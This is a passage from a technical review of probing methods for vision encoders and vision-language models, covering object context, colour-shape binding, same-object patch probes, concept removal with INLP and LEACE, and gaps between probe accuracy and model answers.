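where p(a) is the share of images that contain object a and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. Suppose toasters appear in 1% of images, microwaves in 2%, and the two together in 0.5%. They occur together 25 times as often as chance would predict, and the NPMI is log 25 / −log 0.005, or about 0.61. A pair that occurs together exactly as often as chance predicts scores 0, even if both objects are rare. This measure would also be a fairer basis for SOMO's far and close variants than raw co-occurrence.

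For each kind of object in COCO, the researchers compared photographs in which it had typical companions with photographs in which it had atypical ones. A linear probe on a frozen DINOv3 encoder identified the objects present with an F1 score of 71.8 when the companions were typical and 63.2 when they were atypical. CLIP and OpenCLIP, which the researchers tested without training a probe, scored 9.5 and 11.0 points lower with atypical companions on a different measure, mean average precision.

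Photographs that show an object with atypical neighbors may be harder for other reasons, such as smaller objects. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 realistic scenes in which an object appears alone or with up to five others. On scenes with up to four other objects, the DINOv3 probe averaged 63.5 when those objects were typical neighbors and 39.6 when they were atypical. The gap reached 37.2 points with four other objects. The average gap was larger in newer encoders, rising from 19.3 points in the original DINO to 21.5 in DINOv2 and 23.9 in DINOv3.

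Faulty pictures don't seem to explain the drop in detection. On an earlier version of the scenes, people found 98.3% of the main objects without companion objects and 97.3% with companions that never appear alongside them in COCO's training images. A DINOv3 encoder that the researchers had trained further on COCO fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

Gairola and colleagues' results show that much of the gap comes from the probe, although they argue that any gap that remains when the encoder is frozen must come from the encoder. When they trained the probe on photographs with extra objects pasted in, favouring unlikely combinations, the gap on the generated scenes shrank from 23.9 to 6.0 points without any change to the encoder. The score with atypical companions rose from 39.6 to 68.1. The ordinary probe had apparently learned to treat a microwave as evidence of a toaster. Some of the pasted objects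 were generated, which may have raised scores on generated scenes in general, but the score with typical companions rose by only 10.6 points.

*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compares an object's vectors inside vision-language models with and without the background to study the influence of context. The models tended to identify objects more accurately when removing the background changed these vectors less.

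All of this concerns recognition. A probe that misses a giraffe beside a toaster has not detected that the giraffe is out of place, and even a probe that identifies both objects correctly may not have detected it.

### Weird pictures

Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested directly whether models could tell strange images from normal ones. They used 204 images from the WHOOPS! collection, half normal and half strange, such as one of a man vacuuming a beach. They also made a larger set, WEIRD, by having GPT-4o write pairs of normal and strange captions and an image generator illustrate them. After manual filtering, 824 images remained. The table gives the percentage of images that people and models classified correctly.

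| | WHOOPS! | WEIRD |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 82.2 |
| Linear probe inside LLaVA, best result | 73.5 | 85.3 |
| SigLIP, without further training | 50.5 | 48.9 |
| SigLIP, after further training on the task | 73.0 | 81.6 |

The linear probes read the inner layers of the language model in LLaVA, a family of vision-language models. The image reaches those layers through a vision encoder, but the language model may add its own knowledge of what is normal. SigLIP is closer to the subject of this report, but the researchers didn't use a linear probe on the frozen encoder. They either compared its image vectors with the words for normal and strange, which did about as well as guessing, or trained it further on the task. A linear probe would have shown whether the information was there before the extra training.

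Generated images avoid SOMO's main problem because they contain no pasted patches, but a probe could still use style to tell strange images from normal ones. When one version of LLaVA described the WHOOPS! images, it used words such as "digital" or "artistic" for 68 of the strange images and 37 of the normal ones. Either the strange images looked more artificial or LLaVA inferred from their content that they could not be photographs. In the first case, a probe could succeed by detecting style alone.

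On WEIRD, the probe's answers matched the labels more often than people's did. The probe was trained on hundreds of labelled examples, while people had seen only ten, so it may have learned traces of how the images were made as well as what makes them odd. Some of what it learned carries over between datasets, since a probe trained on WEIRD classified 75.0% of the WHOOPS! images correctly, and one trained on WHOOPS! classified 79.6% of WEIRD correctly. However, the two sets are not independent, because Rykov and colleagues gave GPT-4o examples from WHOOPS! to imitate when they created WEIRD.

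### Edits that fit the scene

*Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) introduces COinCO, a dataset that comes close to supplying the control that SOMO lacks. The researchers took COCO photographs and used an image generator to replace one object in each with an object of a randomly chosen kind. Every picture is therefore edited, whether or not the new object fits the scene. Three large vision-language models judged whether each new object fitted, based on its location, its size and the objects around it. They agreed on 73,929 pictures, 9,050 with an object that fitted and 64,879 with one that didn't. In a sample of 1,000, people agreed with 95.1% of these labels.

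CAT-Net, a program that looks for traces of image manipulation, could still distinguish edited pixels from untouched ones, with an AUC of 0.974. A probe trained to separate altered pictures from originals could therefore succeed without using meaning, as in SOMO. Detecting an edit would not be enough to separate objects that fit from objects that don't.

Instead of probing frozen encoders, Yang and colleagues trained small vision-language models to judge whether an object's location and size suited the scene and whether it belonged with the objects around it. Training raised the models' average accuracy from 66.2% to 73.7%. To check that the models had not learned to spot traces of editing, the researchers also tested them on 2,000 unedited photographs, where average accuracy rose from 63.1% to 87.2%. But the correct answer for these photographs was always that the object fitted, so accuracy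 would also have risen if the models had merely become more likely to give that answer.

A linear probe on COinCO could also score well just by learning which objects are usually out of place, since a randomly inserted giraffe rarely fits while a cup fits in many rooms. To prevent this, each kind of object would have to fit the scene in the same share of test images. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) provides 15 edited versions of each scene, in which the new object has low, medium or high relatedness to the setting. If a probe detected poor fit, its scores should change step by step with relatedness.

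Success on such a balanced test would suggest that the encoder represents something about how objects go together, because a linear probe can't compute this from the objects separately. Suppose an image's vector were the sum of one vector for each object in it. The probe's score would then be the sum of a score for each object. Toaster with microwave and giraffe with zebra are ordinary pairs, while toaster with zebra and giraffe with microwave are odd. The two ordinary pairs contain the same four objects as the two odd pairs, so their scores add up to the same total, and the probe can't score both odd pairs above both ordinary ones.

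## Testing whether encoders record which parts and properties belong together

A picture of a red cube and a blue ball contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue cube and a red ball. An encoder could record "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" perfectly and still give both pictures the same vector. Psychologists call keeping track of which features belong to the same object "binding". Reverse probing can show that an encoder groups red squares together, but when a picture contains only one object, the encoder can't assign a feature to the wrong one. Tests of binding therefore need pictures with at least two objects.

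### Which colour belongs to which object

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, began with a known weakness of CLIP. They paired pictures of two coloured objects with a correct caption and a copy of that caption with the colours swapped. CLIP's vector for the picture was more similar to the vector for the correct caption in only 50% to 56% of cases, where guessing gives 50%.

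Either CLIP's vectors don't record which colour belongs to which object, or they do and the comparison between image and caption fails to detect it. A probe can distinguish these explanations because it uses only the image vector.

The researchers used two sets of computer-generated scenes. Each scene in the first set showed two different shapes, chosen from a cube, a ball and a cylinder, each in one of eight colours. Each scene in the second set showed two of twelve animals in unnatural colours, such as a red zebra and a blue lion, with positions and backgrounds varied so that an animal's colour could not be inferred from its position. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each kind of object. For example, they trained the cube probe only on scenes with a cube, to predict the cube's colour. The test scenes contained pairs of coloured objects that did not appear together in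 the training scenes.

The probes were right 96% of the time for the shapes and 95% for the animals. A probe that detected the two colours in a picture, but not which belonged to the cube, could pick one of them. It would be right half the time when the colours differed and always in the one scene in eight where they matched, or about 56% of the time overall (a new calculation). That is a better baseline than the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours.

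Koishigarina and colleagues therefore built a comparison encoder. They reset CLIP's weights to random values and trained the network only to predict which colours a picture contained, which doesn't require tracking what each colour belongs to. Probes on its image vectors scored 0.66, against 0.96 for CLIP's own, so CLIP's image vectors contain the pairing. But the comparison encoder's vectors also record more than a list of colours. The same procedure applied to CLIP's text encoder gave 0.85, so a network can retain much of the pairing without being trained to do so.

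Accuracy on the shapes fell from about 0.9 with two objects per scene to about 0.6 with ten. Part of this drop comes from stricter scoring, since crowded scenes could contain several cubes and the probe had to get all their colours right.

In another test, each picture was full of green balls and red cubes, and a linear probe had to detect whether it also contained a single red ball. Accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects. However, adding a red ball also leaves one more red object than cubes, so a probe could succeed by using very precise counts of colours and shapes. Michalkiewicz and colleagues kept those counts equal in their cluttered scenes, where SigLIP's summary vector was almost useless.

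### Why matching captions still fails

An image vector and a caption vector can both encode which color goes with which shape, but in different dimensions. Suppose each vector has three numbers, and the first is 1 whenever the image or caption contains red, blue, a cube and a ball. The image encoder uses the second number for the pairing, so a red cube with a blue ball gives (1, 1, 0) and a blue cube with a red ball gives (1, −1, 0). The text encoder uses the third number, so the corresponding captions give (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). A linear probe can read the pairing from either kind of vector, but the dot product of either image vector with either caption vector is 1, so it can't be used to pick the correct caption.

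A matrix that moves the captions' third number into second place would solve this. The captions become (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and their dot products with the picture become 2 and 0. Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix, A, and replaced the usual comparison i·t between an image vector i and a caption vector t with

i·(At).

Training started with A as a matrix that changes nothing and adjusted it to score a picture's own caption above other captions, including copies with the colours swapped, while CLIP stayed frozen. Accuracy at choosing the correct caption rose from 0.58 to 0.95 on test scenes with shapes and from 0.50 to 0.94 on test scenes with animals. The probes' weights also fit this explanation. On the shapes, the correction raised the similarity between the weights of the image and caption probes from 0.20 to 0.75, where 1 means that they point the same way.

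The gain was smaller on photographs. On SugarCrepe, a test whose wrong captions are fluent and sensible, a smaller CLIP model's accuracy at rejecting captions with swapped words rose from 0.62 to 0.74. The corrected model was slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) examined how the image vector stores the pairing in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector for each coloured object. In the animal scenes, such sums accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation, compared with 47% to 53% in an untrained network. When they subtracted the vector for one coloured shape from a scene's vector and added the vector for another, probes read the result as the edited scene 98% of the time.

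A sum of vectors can therefore preserve which properties belong to which object. Adding separate vectors for "red", "cube", "blue" and "ball" gives the same total for a red cube with a blue ball as for a blue cube with a red ball. If each object instead has a vector that is more than the sum of its properties, the two totals can differ. But to the extent that a scene's vector is only a sum of objects, a linear probe still can't use it to tell unusual combinations of objects from ordinary ones, as with the toaster and the zebra.

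CLIP does not seem to build these object vectors by a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict a scene's vector from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on coloured objects absent from training. Probes could usually read individual colours and shapes from the predicted vectors, with over 80% accuracy once training covered more than 30% of the objects. For image vectors, the probes identified complete objects at most 20% of the time. If CLIP largely memorises "red cube" and "blue cube" as separate items, its image and text encoders share no rule that would make them agree, which may explain the failure with captions.

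This also limits what the corrected comparison shows. The test scenes contained new pairs of objects, but with only 24 possible coloured shapes and about 154 pairs in training, the matrix had almost certainly been trained on every individual object. It might not help with a purple cylinder if none appeared in training. Single-vector encoders can overcome this limit, however. Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial scenes with 125,000 possible objects, and accuracy on objects left out of training went from below chance to nearly perfect when the share of objects included in training rose from 30% to 40%.

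### Binding in crowded scenes

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured binding in bits, using the same kind of calculation as reverse probing. Their pictures contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes, and a probe had to determine which ones. In the test pictures, the uncertainty about which shapes were present was 39.9 bits.

Some of the information that a probe recovers is only about which colours and shapes are present, because a picture without green has no green star. Huang and colleagues subtracted this part to isolate the information about binding. The table gives the share of the available information that probes recovered from DINOv2-Large.

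| Input and probe | All information about the objects | Beyond the colours and shapes present |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary vector, quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary vector, deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors, attention | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A quadratic probe can multiply the vector's numbers together, so it can respond to the combination of "red" and "cube". In these crowded scenes the linear probe recovered almost no binding, although linear probes had done very well on CLIP with two objects. The choice of encoder is unlikely to explain the difference, because in a similar test Huang and colleagues recovered more binding from CLIP (47.7%) than from DINOv2 (41.8%). The number of objects probably matters more. The share of binding recovered from DINOv2 also fell, from 58.7% to 45.0%, as the researchers lowered the camera and objects hid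 more of one another.

The patch vectors kept nearly everything, which agrees with what Michalkiewicz and colleagues found in SigLIP. But a coloured shape that fits within a few patches is an easy case. A bus or a person can cover dozens of patches, and the encoder must then also record which ones belong together.

### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe on pairs of patches from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. For patches with vectors x and y, the probability that both belong to the same object is

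p = σ((W₁x)·(W₂y) + b).

The matrices W₁ and W₂ project each vector onto a shorter one, and the dot product measures how well the projections match. W₂ is W₁ with the signs of some rows reversed, so the order of the patches doesn't matter. Suppose the projections turn every patch on a mug into (2, 0) and every patch on a plate into (0, 2), and b is −2. Two mug patches have a dot product of 4, so p = σ(4 − 2), or about 0.88. A mug patch and a plate patch have a dot product of 0, so p = σ(0 − 2), or about 0.12.

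A linear probe can't do this, because it only adds a score for one patch to a score for the other. In the experiments, quadratic probes clearly outperformed linear ones.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" gives a baseline accuracy of 72.6%. The table shows the accuracy at each encoder's best layer. Its last column, calculated for this report, expresses the improvement over the baseline as a share of the largest possible improvement.

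| Encoder | Accuracy | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% |
| Trained on labels, large | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP, large | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE, large | 76.3% | 14% |

Li and colleagues concluded that encoders acquire binding through particular kinds of training, since MAE has much the same architecture as the others. They also report that a simple rule, which labels two patches "same" whenever the distance between them is below a threshold, reaches 77.2%, slightly more than the MAE probe. The paper describes this distance as one between embeddings, but it introduces the rule as a summary of the dataset's statistics, so it may mean distance in the picture.

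To see what the signal contributes, the researchers took the part of each patch vector that the probe reads, at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, and shuffled it among the patches of an image. They then retrained a simple classifier to outline individual objects. The classifier's overlap with the true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the encoder's loss on one of its original training tasks rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch of an object the average for that object, overlap rose to 37.0%. Some of the damage from shuffling could come simply from disturbing the vectors, because there was no comparison that shuffled an unrelated part of the same size. Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that binding causes better performance.

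### The signal fades with distance

Two random patches from the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well on average without linking distant ones. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) took only pairs from the same object, grouped them by the object's size, and plotted the probe's estimated probability that the patches belonged together against the distance between them. In DINOv3, this probability was 0.74 for pairs less than three patches apart and 0.52 to 0.58 for pairs 15 to 22 patches apart. The curves for small and large objects were nearly identical.

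Singal fitted them with

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance in patches and c is a floor that the probability approaches. The part above the floor starts at a and shrinks to about 37% of its size over each distance λ. The curve fitted ADE20K and also COCO, where λ was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3 and 7.6 for CLIP, with floors of 0.43 and 0.42. MAE's signal was too close to chance to fit.

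The decline appeared with three types of probe: a quadratic one like Li and colleagues', a linear one applied to the products of corresponding numbers in the two vectors, and a small neural network. But the size of the decline varied widely. In DINOv3, the decline from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 with the quadratic probe to 0.44 with the neural network.

Accuracy varied between kinds of pairs, which a single overall figure doesn't show. On pairs from the same object, accuracy was 97.5% for objects covering two to four patches and 61.6% for those covering 64 or more. Probes were 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than two objects of different classes. Comparing the patch vectors directly gave a gap of only about 5 or 6 points, so similar appearance alone doesn't explain the probes' errors. Partly hidden objects were no harder than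 others once Singal compared objects of equal size.

Singal interprets the floor as a signal of object class. Two distant patches of a cow would still match because both are recognisably cow, and so would patches from two different cows. In support of this, the floor and the same-class confusion tended to rise and fall together across layers, but the evidence comes from only four layers in each of two models, and Singal treats it as only suggestive.

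The fading itself has another possible explanation. Singal balanced the number of same-object and different-object pairs in training, but not the distances between patches. Distant patches seldom belong to the same object, so a probe that can infer the patches' positions could learn to classify distant pairs as different-object, even if the encoder recorded membership equally well at any distance. All three types of probe were trained on such pairs, so their agreement doesn't rule this out.

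### Telling one zebra from another

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) removes both shortcuts, distance and class. It compares pairs of patches on one object with pairs that have one patch on each of two objects of the same class in the same photograph, and matches the pairs so that both kinds are equally common at every distance and direction. If two patches on one zebra are three rows and one column apart, the comparison includes a pair with the same offset from two zebras. Before matching, distance alone separated same-object from different-object pairs with an AUC of 0.79 on COCO, but after matching it did no better than chance.

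The study did not train a probe. Plain similarity between patch vectors gave AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight encoders. The signal was stronger in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between patches. A head computes a "query" and a "key" from each patch vector, and how well one patch's query matches another's key determines how much information passes from the second patch to the first. In the best heads, comparisons based on queries, keys and attention gave AUCs of 0.62 to 0.81.

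MAE had one of the highest scores, although the two earlier studies found little binding in it. An attention head computes its queries and keys from the patch vectors, so those vectors must contain the binding information in some form. The probes in the earlier studies therefore missed it, unless the larger MAE they tested is different.

Patches of the same object tend to take information from the same region of the picture, even when they look different. For pairs such as a head and a torso, similarity between DINOv2's patch vectors distinguished parts of the same person from parts of two different people with an AUC of 0.65. Comparing the two patches' attention patterns raised the AUC to 0.95.

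Attention from identical copies of a zebra also went to separate regions, even at layer 10 of 12. By contrast, in a test image with identical red cars, Li and colleagues' probe separated the cars in DINOv2's middle layers but merged them near the end. That observation comes from very few images. In Singal's larger sample, confusion between objects of the same class was greatest halfway through DINOv2 and smallest at its output.

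The shape of an outline also helps. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained same-object probes on pictures of two identical blobs, so colour and texture could not separate them. Rotating every patch in place broke the outlines but left each patch's content and position unchanged. Accuracy usually fell but stayed far above the 50.1% baseline, so the probes relied on both continuous outlines and other cues, such as position.

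### Structure as well as content

Visual words can't capture which parts and properties belong together. Rearranging a photograph's superpixels would not change its Word Content or Sentence Length labels. The odd-man-out test depends on how the parts fit together, but a probe may pass it by detecting the edit. In the colour tests, both pairings are complete scenes with nothing pasted in, and the same-object tests mostly use unedited photographs. A probe needs information about how the contents are arranged, as well as what they are, to answer these tests correctly.

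## Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds

A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov describes this as a main limitation of probing. In one experiment Belinkov reviews, researchers trained language models on data in which some property was the same in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

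*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more direct test, which is to remove the information from the representation and measure how much worse the model performs. The paper tested the language model BERT on reproducing each word of a sentence it was given in full. A linear probe was 85.1% accurate at predicting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always giving the most common answer. Yet removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Removing detailed parts of speech, which a probe predicted with 89.5% accuracy, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in BERT's accuracy was only about 0.09.

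Elazar and colleagues point out that phrase boundaries may still matter earlier in the network. The test only covers what happens after the layer where the researcher removes the information.

### Removing a visual word from an encoder

In 2022, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues adapted this test to images, using the same 50 visual words and four encoders as in the Word Content studies. They followed four steps to measure how much a word such as "fur" matters for naming ImageNet classes.

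1. Train a linear probe to predict from the representation whether the image contains fur.
2. Project every representation onto the directions that have no effect on the probe's score.
3. Train a new probe on the projected representations and project again, until a new probe can only guess.
4. Train a linear classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes on the original representations and another on the projected ones, and compare their top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the five highest-scoring.

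Steps 1 to 3 are an existing method called Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP). For a probe with weights w, one projection replaces the representation h with

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

The dog probe from the first section has w = (2, −1) and c = −0.5, so w·w = 5. For the dog picture, h = (1.5, 0.5) and w·h = 2.5, so the projection subtracts (2.5/5) × (2, −1) and gives (0.5, 1). For the other picture, h = (0.2, 1.1) and w·h = −0.7, which gives (0.48, 0.96). Both results lie on the line h₂ = 2h₁, where w·h is zero, so the probe gives both pictures the same probability of showing a dog, about 0.38.

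One projection may not be enough. The dog picture ended up slightly further along the line, and if that were typical of dog pictures, a new probe could still pick them out. A second projection would reduce every picture to (0, 0), erasing all the information in this two-dimensional example. ResNet-50's vectors have 2,048 numbers, so each projection removes only a small part of the information.

The fourth step differs from the test on BERT, in which Elazar and colleagues left the part of the model that outputs words unchanged. Self-supervised encoders have no classifier of their own, so Oleszkiewicz and colleagues trained one and retrained it after each removal. If the first classifier recognised wolves mostly by their fur, the retrained one could switch to ears and snouts, and the loss would still be small. The test therefore measures how much of the removed information a new classifier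 can't replace.

### Colour matters about as much as form

The researchers ranked the words for each of the six features from Marr's theory by the ratings from their survey of 97 volunteers, then removed the top five for each feature. The table gives the loss in top-5 accuracy in percentage points, with newly calculated averages in the last row.

| Encoder | Accuracy before | Brightness | Colour | Texture | Lines | Shape | Form |
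|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 82.5% | 3.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| SimCLR v2 | 86.0% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| BYOL | 86.5% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| SwAV | 92.4% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Average | | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The paper's abstract emphasises that removing solid forms lowers accuracy much more than removing textures. The drop is larger for all four encoders, but by only 0.9 points on average. Removing colour words lowers accuracy as much as removing forms, and removing flat shapes lowers it least, so the results don't support a general claim that classification depends more on geometry than on surface appearance. The paper also states that every encoder except MoCo is least sensitive to texture, but in its table SwAV loses the least accuracy when shape is removed.

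Small differences in the table are unreliable because each figure is based on only five words. The sets can also overlap, since some words, such as the one that looked like grass, have high ratings for more than one feature. The order of the features depends on how many words were removed. For SwAV and BYOL, brightness mattered most at first, and form became more important as the researchers removed more words.

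The losses were only weakly related to how easily probes could detect the words. The correlation with Word Content scores ranged from 0.14 for SimCLR v2 to 0.52 for MoCo v1. Even at 0.52, detectability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in losses. In SimCLR v2, probes detected words for lines and words for forms about equally well, but removing the form words reduced performance by 2.5 points and removing the line words reduced it by 1.7. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues conclude that Word Content measures what a representation contains and can't replace a test of what a classifier needs. This is reasonable, although noise in either measure would also weaken the correlation.

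### What else the removal destroys

A large enough change to a representation lowers accuracy no matter what information it removes. Elazar and colleagues therefore used two controls. In the first, they removed as many random directions as they had removed for the property, and counted the property as important only if removing it lowered accuracy more. In the second, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its last part. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss.

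The visual study reports neither control, and it doesn't report how many directions each word required. If form words took more rounds of projection than texture words, the extra rounds alone could explain why removing form words did more damage.

Later work on BERT shows how serious this problem can be. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with INLP and two newer methods. The table compares INLP with LEACE, one of the newer methods. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

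| Property removed | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

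BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so INLP left almost nothing of them in the first two cases, and removing random directions did even more damage. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, those two results give no evidence that BERT uses the property. LEACE removed far fewer directions, and its effect was clearly larger than that of random removal in every case. BERT does use the properties, but much less than the INLP results suggested. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the labels back, accuracy recovered to at least 96.6% after LEACE for all three properties, but only to 87.1% for grammatical role after INLP.

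*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training of probes with a formula. It makes the smallest change to the representations, in average squared distance, that removes any linear relationship between them and the label. If the label of every image is known, a version of the method can shift the representations of images with and without the labelled feature, each group as a whole, until the two groups' averages are equal. For example, if a quarter of the images contain fur, their average moves three quarters of the way towards the other group's average, which moves the remaining quarter.

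*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the standard version removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no label such as fur. Erasing five visual words would then remove at most five of ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions, and removing five random directions would be an easy control. No one seems to have repeated the visual experiment this way.

Even after LEACE, a linear score can have an AUC different from 0.5, because two groups with the same average can have different distributions of scores. Suppose the score is 1, 1 and −2 for three pictures with fur and 0 for every picture without it. Both averages are 0, but if each picture with fur is paired with each picture without it, the one with fur scores higher in two thirds of the pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. A researcher who checks the removal with AUC could wrongly conclude that it had failed.

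A better removal method also can't separate a property from others that occur with it. Fur occurs mostly in pictures of mammals, so the direction that separates pictures with fur from those without it also partly separates mammals from vehicles. Removing that direction would hurt a classifier that relied only on the difference between mammals and vehicles. SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE, preserves the relationship between the representation and the labels of the main task. This helps developers delete an unwanted attribute, but it is less useful for finding out what the attribute contributed to that task.

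### Between the encoder and the answer

Vision-language models produce their own answers, which researchers can compare with what probes find at every stage from the encoder to the last layer. The two can differ. For example, PaliGemma could rarely name an object's usual colour even though a probe could read it. Studies from 2026 have looked for the stage at which such information is lost.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in one respect, such as which of a truck's blinkers is on. It distinguishes "perceptual failure", when probes can't read the answer from the model's last layer, from "cognitive failure", when they can but the model still answers wrongly. The table gives percentage accuracies for objects 5 metres away, where guessing gives 50%. The encoder probes read the average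 of all patches. The other probes read the vector the model uses to compute its next word.

| Model | Blinker: answers | Blinker: encoder probe | Blinker: last-layer probe | Bicycle direction: answers | Bicycle direction: encoder probe | Bicycle direction: last-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 100.0 | 57.7 | 100.0 | 49.0 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 100.0 | 52.8 | 99.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 75.0 |
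| InternVL3.5 | 50.0 | 53.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 70.1 | 79.0 |
| VST, before reinforcement learning | 58.0 | 55.7 | 98.1 | 49.0 | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| VST, after reinforcement learning | 81.0 | 55.9 | 99.7 | 38.0 | 82.0 | 87.0 |

The encoder scores for the blinker are low mainly because averaging the patches removes the distinction between left and right. Probes did much better on Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL when they received a separate average for each half of the picture. In the middle layers of the language model, probes can easily read the answer even from a single vector. The vector that determines InternVL3.5's next word therefore contains the answer, but the model still does no better than guessing.

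Reinforcement learning didn't help VST with the bicycle, but it raised accuracy on the blinkers from 58% to 81% while the probe scores hardly changed. For the blinkers, the training seems to have changed how the model uses the information rather than whether it has it.

The choice of output word may explain part of the gap between probe and answer. Several items in a model's vocabulary can mean nearly the same thing and split the probability between them. In some tasks, a small classifier that combined the scores of such variants nearly closed the gap, but in others it didn't help.

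The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on hundreds of labelled pictures from the same simulator, while the models answered without such training. Probes for the presence of pedestrians were still right on 82% to 98% of real street photographs, but probes for blinkers and bicycles were not tested on real photographs.

The researchers tested whether a probe's direction can affect the output by adding it to the language model's vectors while the model described a picture. This switched the described blinker from left to right, or the reverse, in 77% to 100% of usable cases. They counted a case as a success if any of five strengths worked, and they did not compare the results with random directions. In DriveFusionQA, a model adapted to driving, the same method changed the described number of pedestrians in only 3 of 38 cases, although probes could read the number well.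 Even a successful change shows only that the direction can affect the answer, not that the model normally relies on it.

### Arrows in diagrams

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL 8B on diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows. The model named an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when asked which way an arrow pointed (53.9%) or whether a path of several arrows joined two shapes (55.9%).

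The researchers trained probes on individual vectors throughout the model. At first, some probes output whatever colour was in a patch, whether or not it belonged to the right shape. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams in which the shape or arrow in question was missing and the correct answer was "absent".

Probes could read a shape's properties from patches near the shape, and they did so more accurately in deeper layers of the encoder. For properties of arrows, probes did little better than guessing throughout the encoder. They did better in the language model, at the words in the question that name the shapes or the arrow. The encoder's patches must have contained the information needed to work out the arrows' properties, but a linear probe could recover little of it from any single patch vector.

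Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the model has usable signals for direction and paths but fails to turn them into answers. The evidence for paths is weak, because the probes scored only slightly above chance. With 200 test pictures for each layout, random variation alone moves a score near 50% by about 3.5 points, and the highest-scoring of many positions will often look better than it is.

They also tested whether the model needs the vectors that probes can read. They replaced these vectors with an average vector and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing the same number of vectors at random positions. For the shape of a node, the targeted replacement lowered accuracy by 55.7 points more than the random one near the end of the encoder, and by 52.0 points more at the start of the language model. The difference was 10.4 points halfway through the language model and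 zero near the end. By then the model has apparently moved the information it needs from the image positions to the words of the question.

This test can't show whether the model uses its information about direction, because the model's accuracy was already close to chance and could hardly fall further.

### Answers that stay the same when the evidence is blurred

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, changed the picture instead of the vectors. Software found the part of the image that a question was about and blurred it. If p is the model's probability for each possible next word with the original picture and p′ the probability with the blurred one, the change is

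Σ p · log(p / p′),

which is zero if nothing changes. Zhang classed a question as insensitive if the result was below 0.05. Across six models and three collections of questions about images, this applied to 40% to 97% of the questions. Blurring the whole picture changed the output far more often. In a test of 200 questions with Qwen3-VL, the insensitive share was then only 6%.

Zhang took 83 questions to which Qwen3-VL was insensitive and trained linear probes to tell blurred pictures from clear ones. Probes on the six models' own encoders were right 72% to 79% of the time, but blurring the picture changed the models' most probable next word for only 2% to 11% of these questions. On questions to which Qwen3-VL was sensitive, the probes were right 86% to 91% of the time, and the answers also changed more often.

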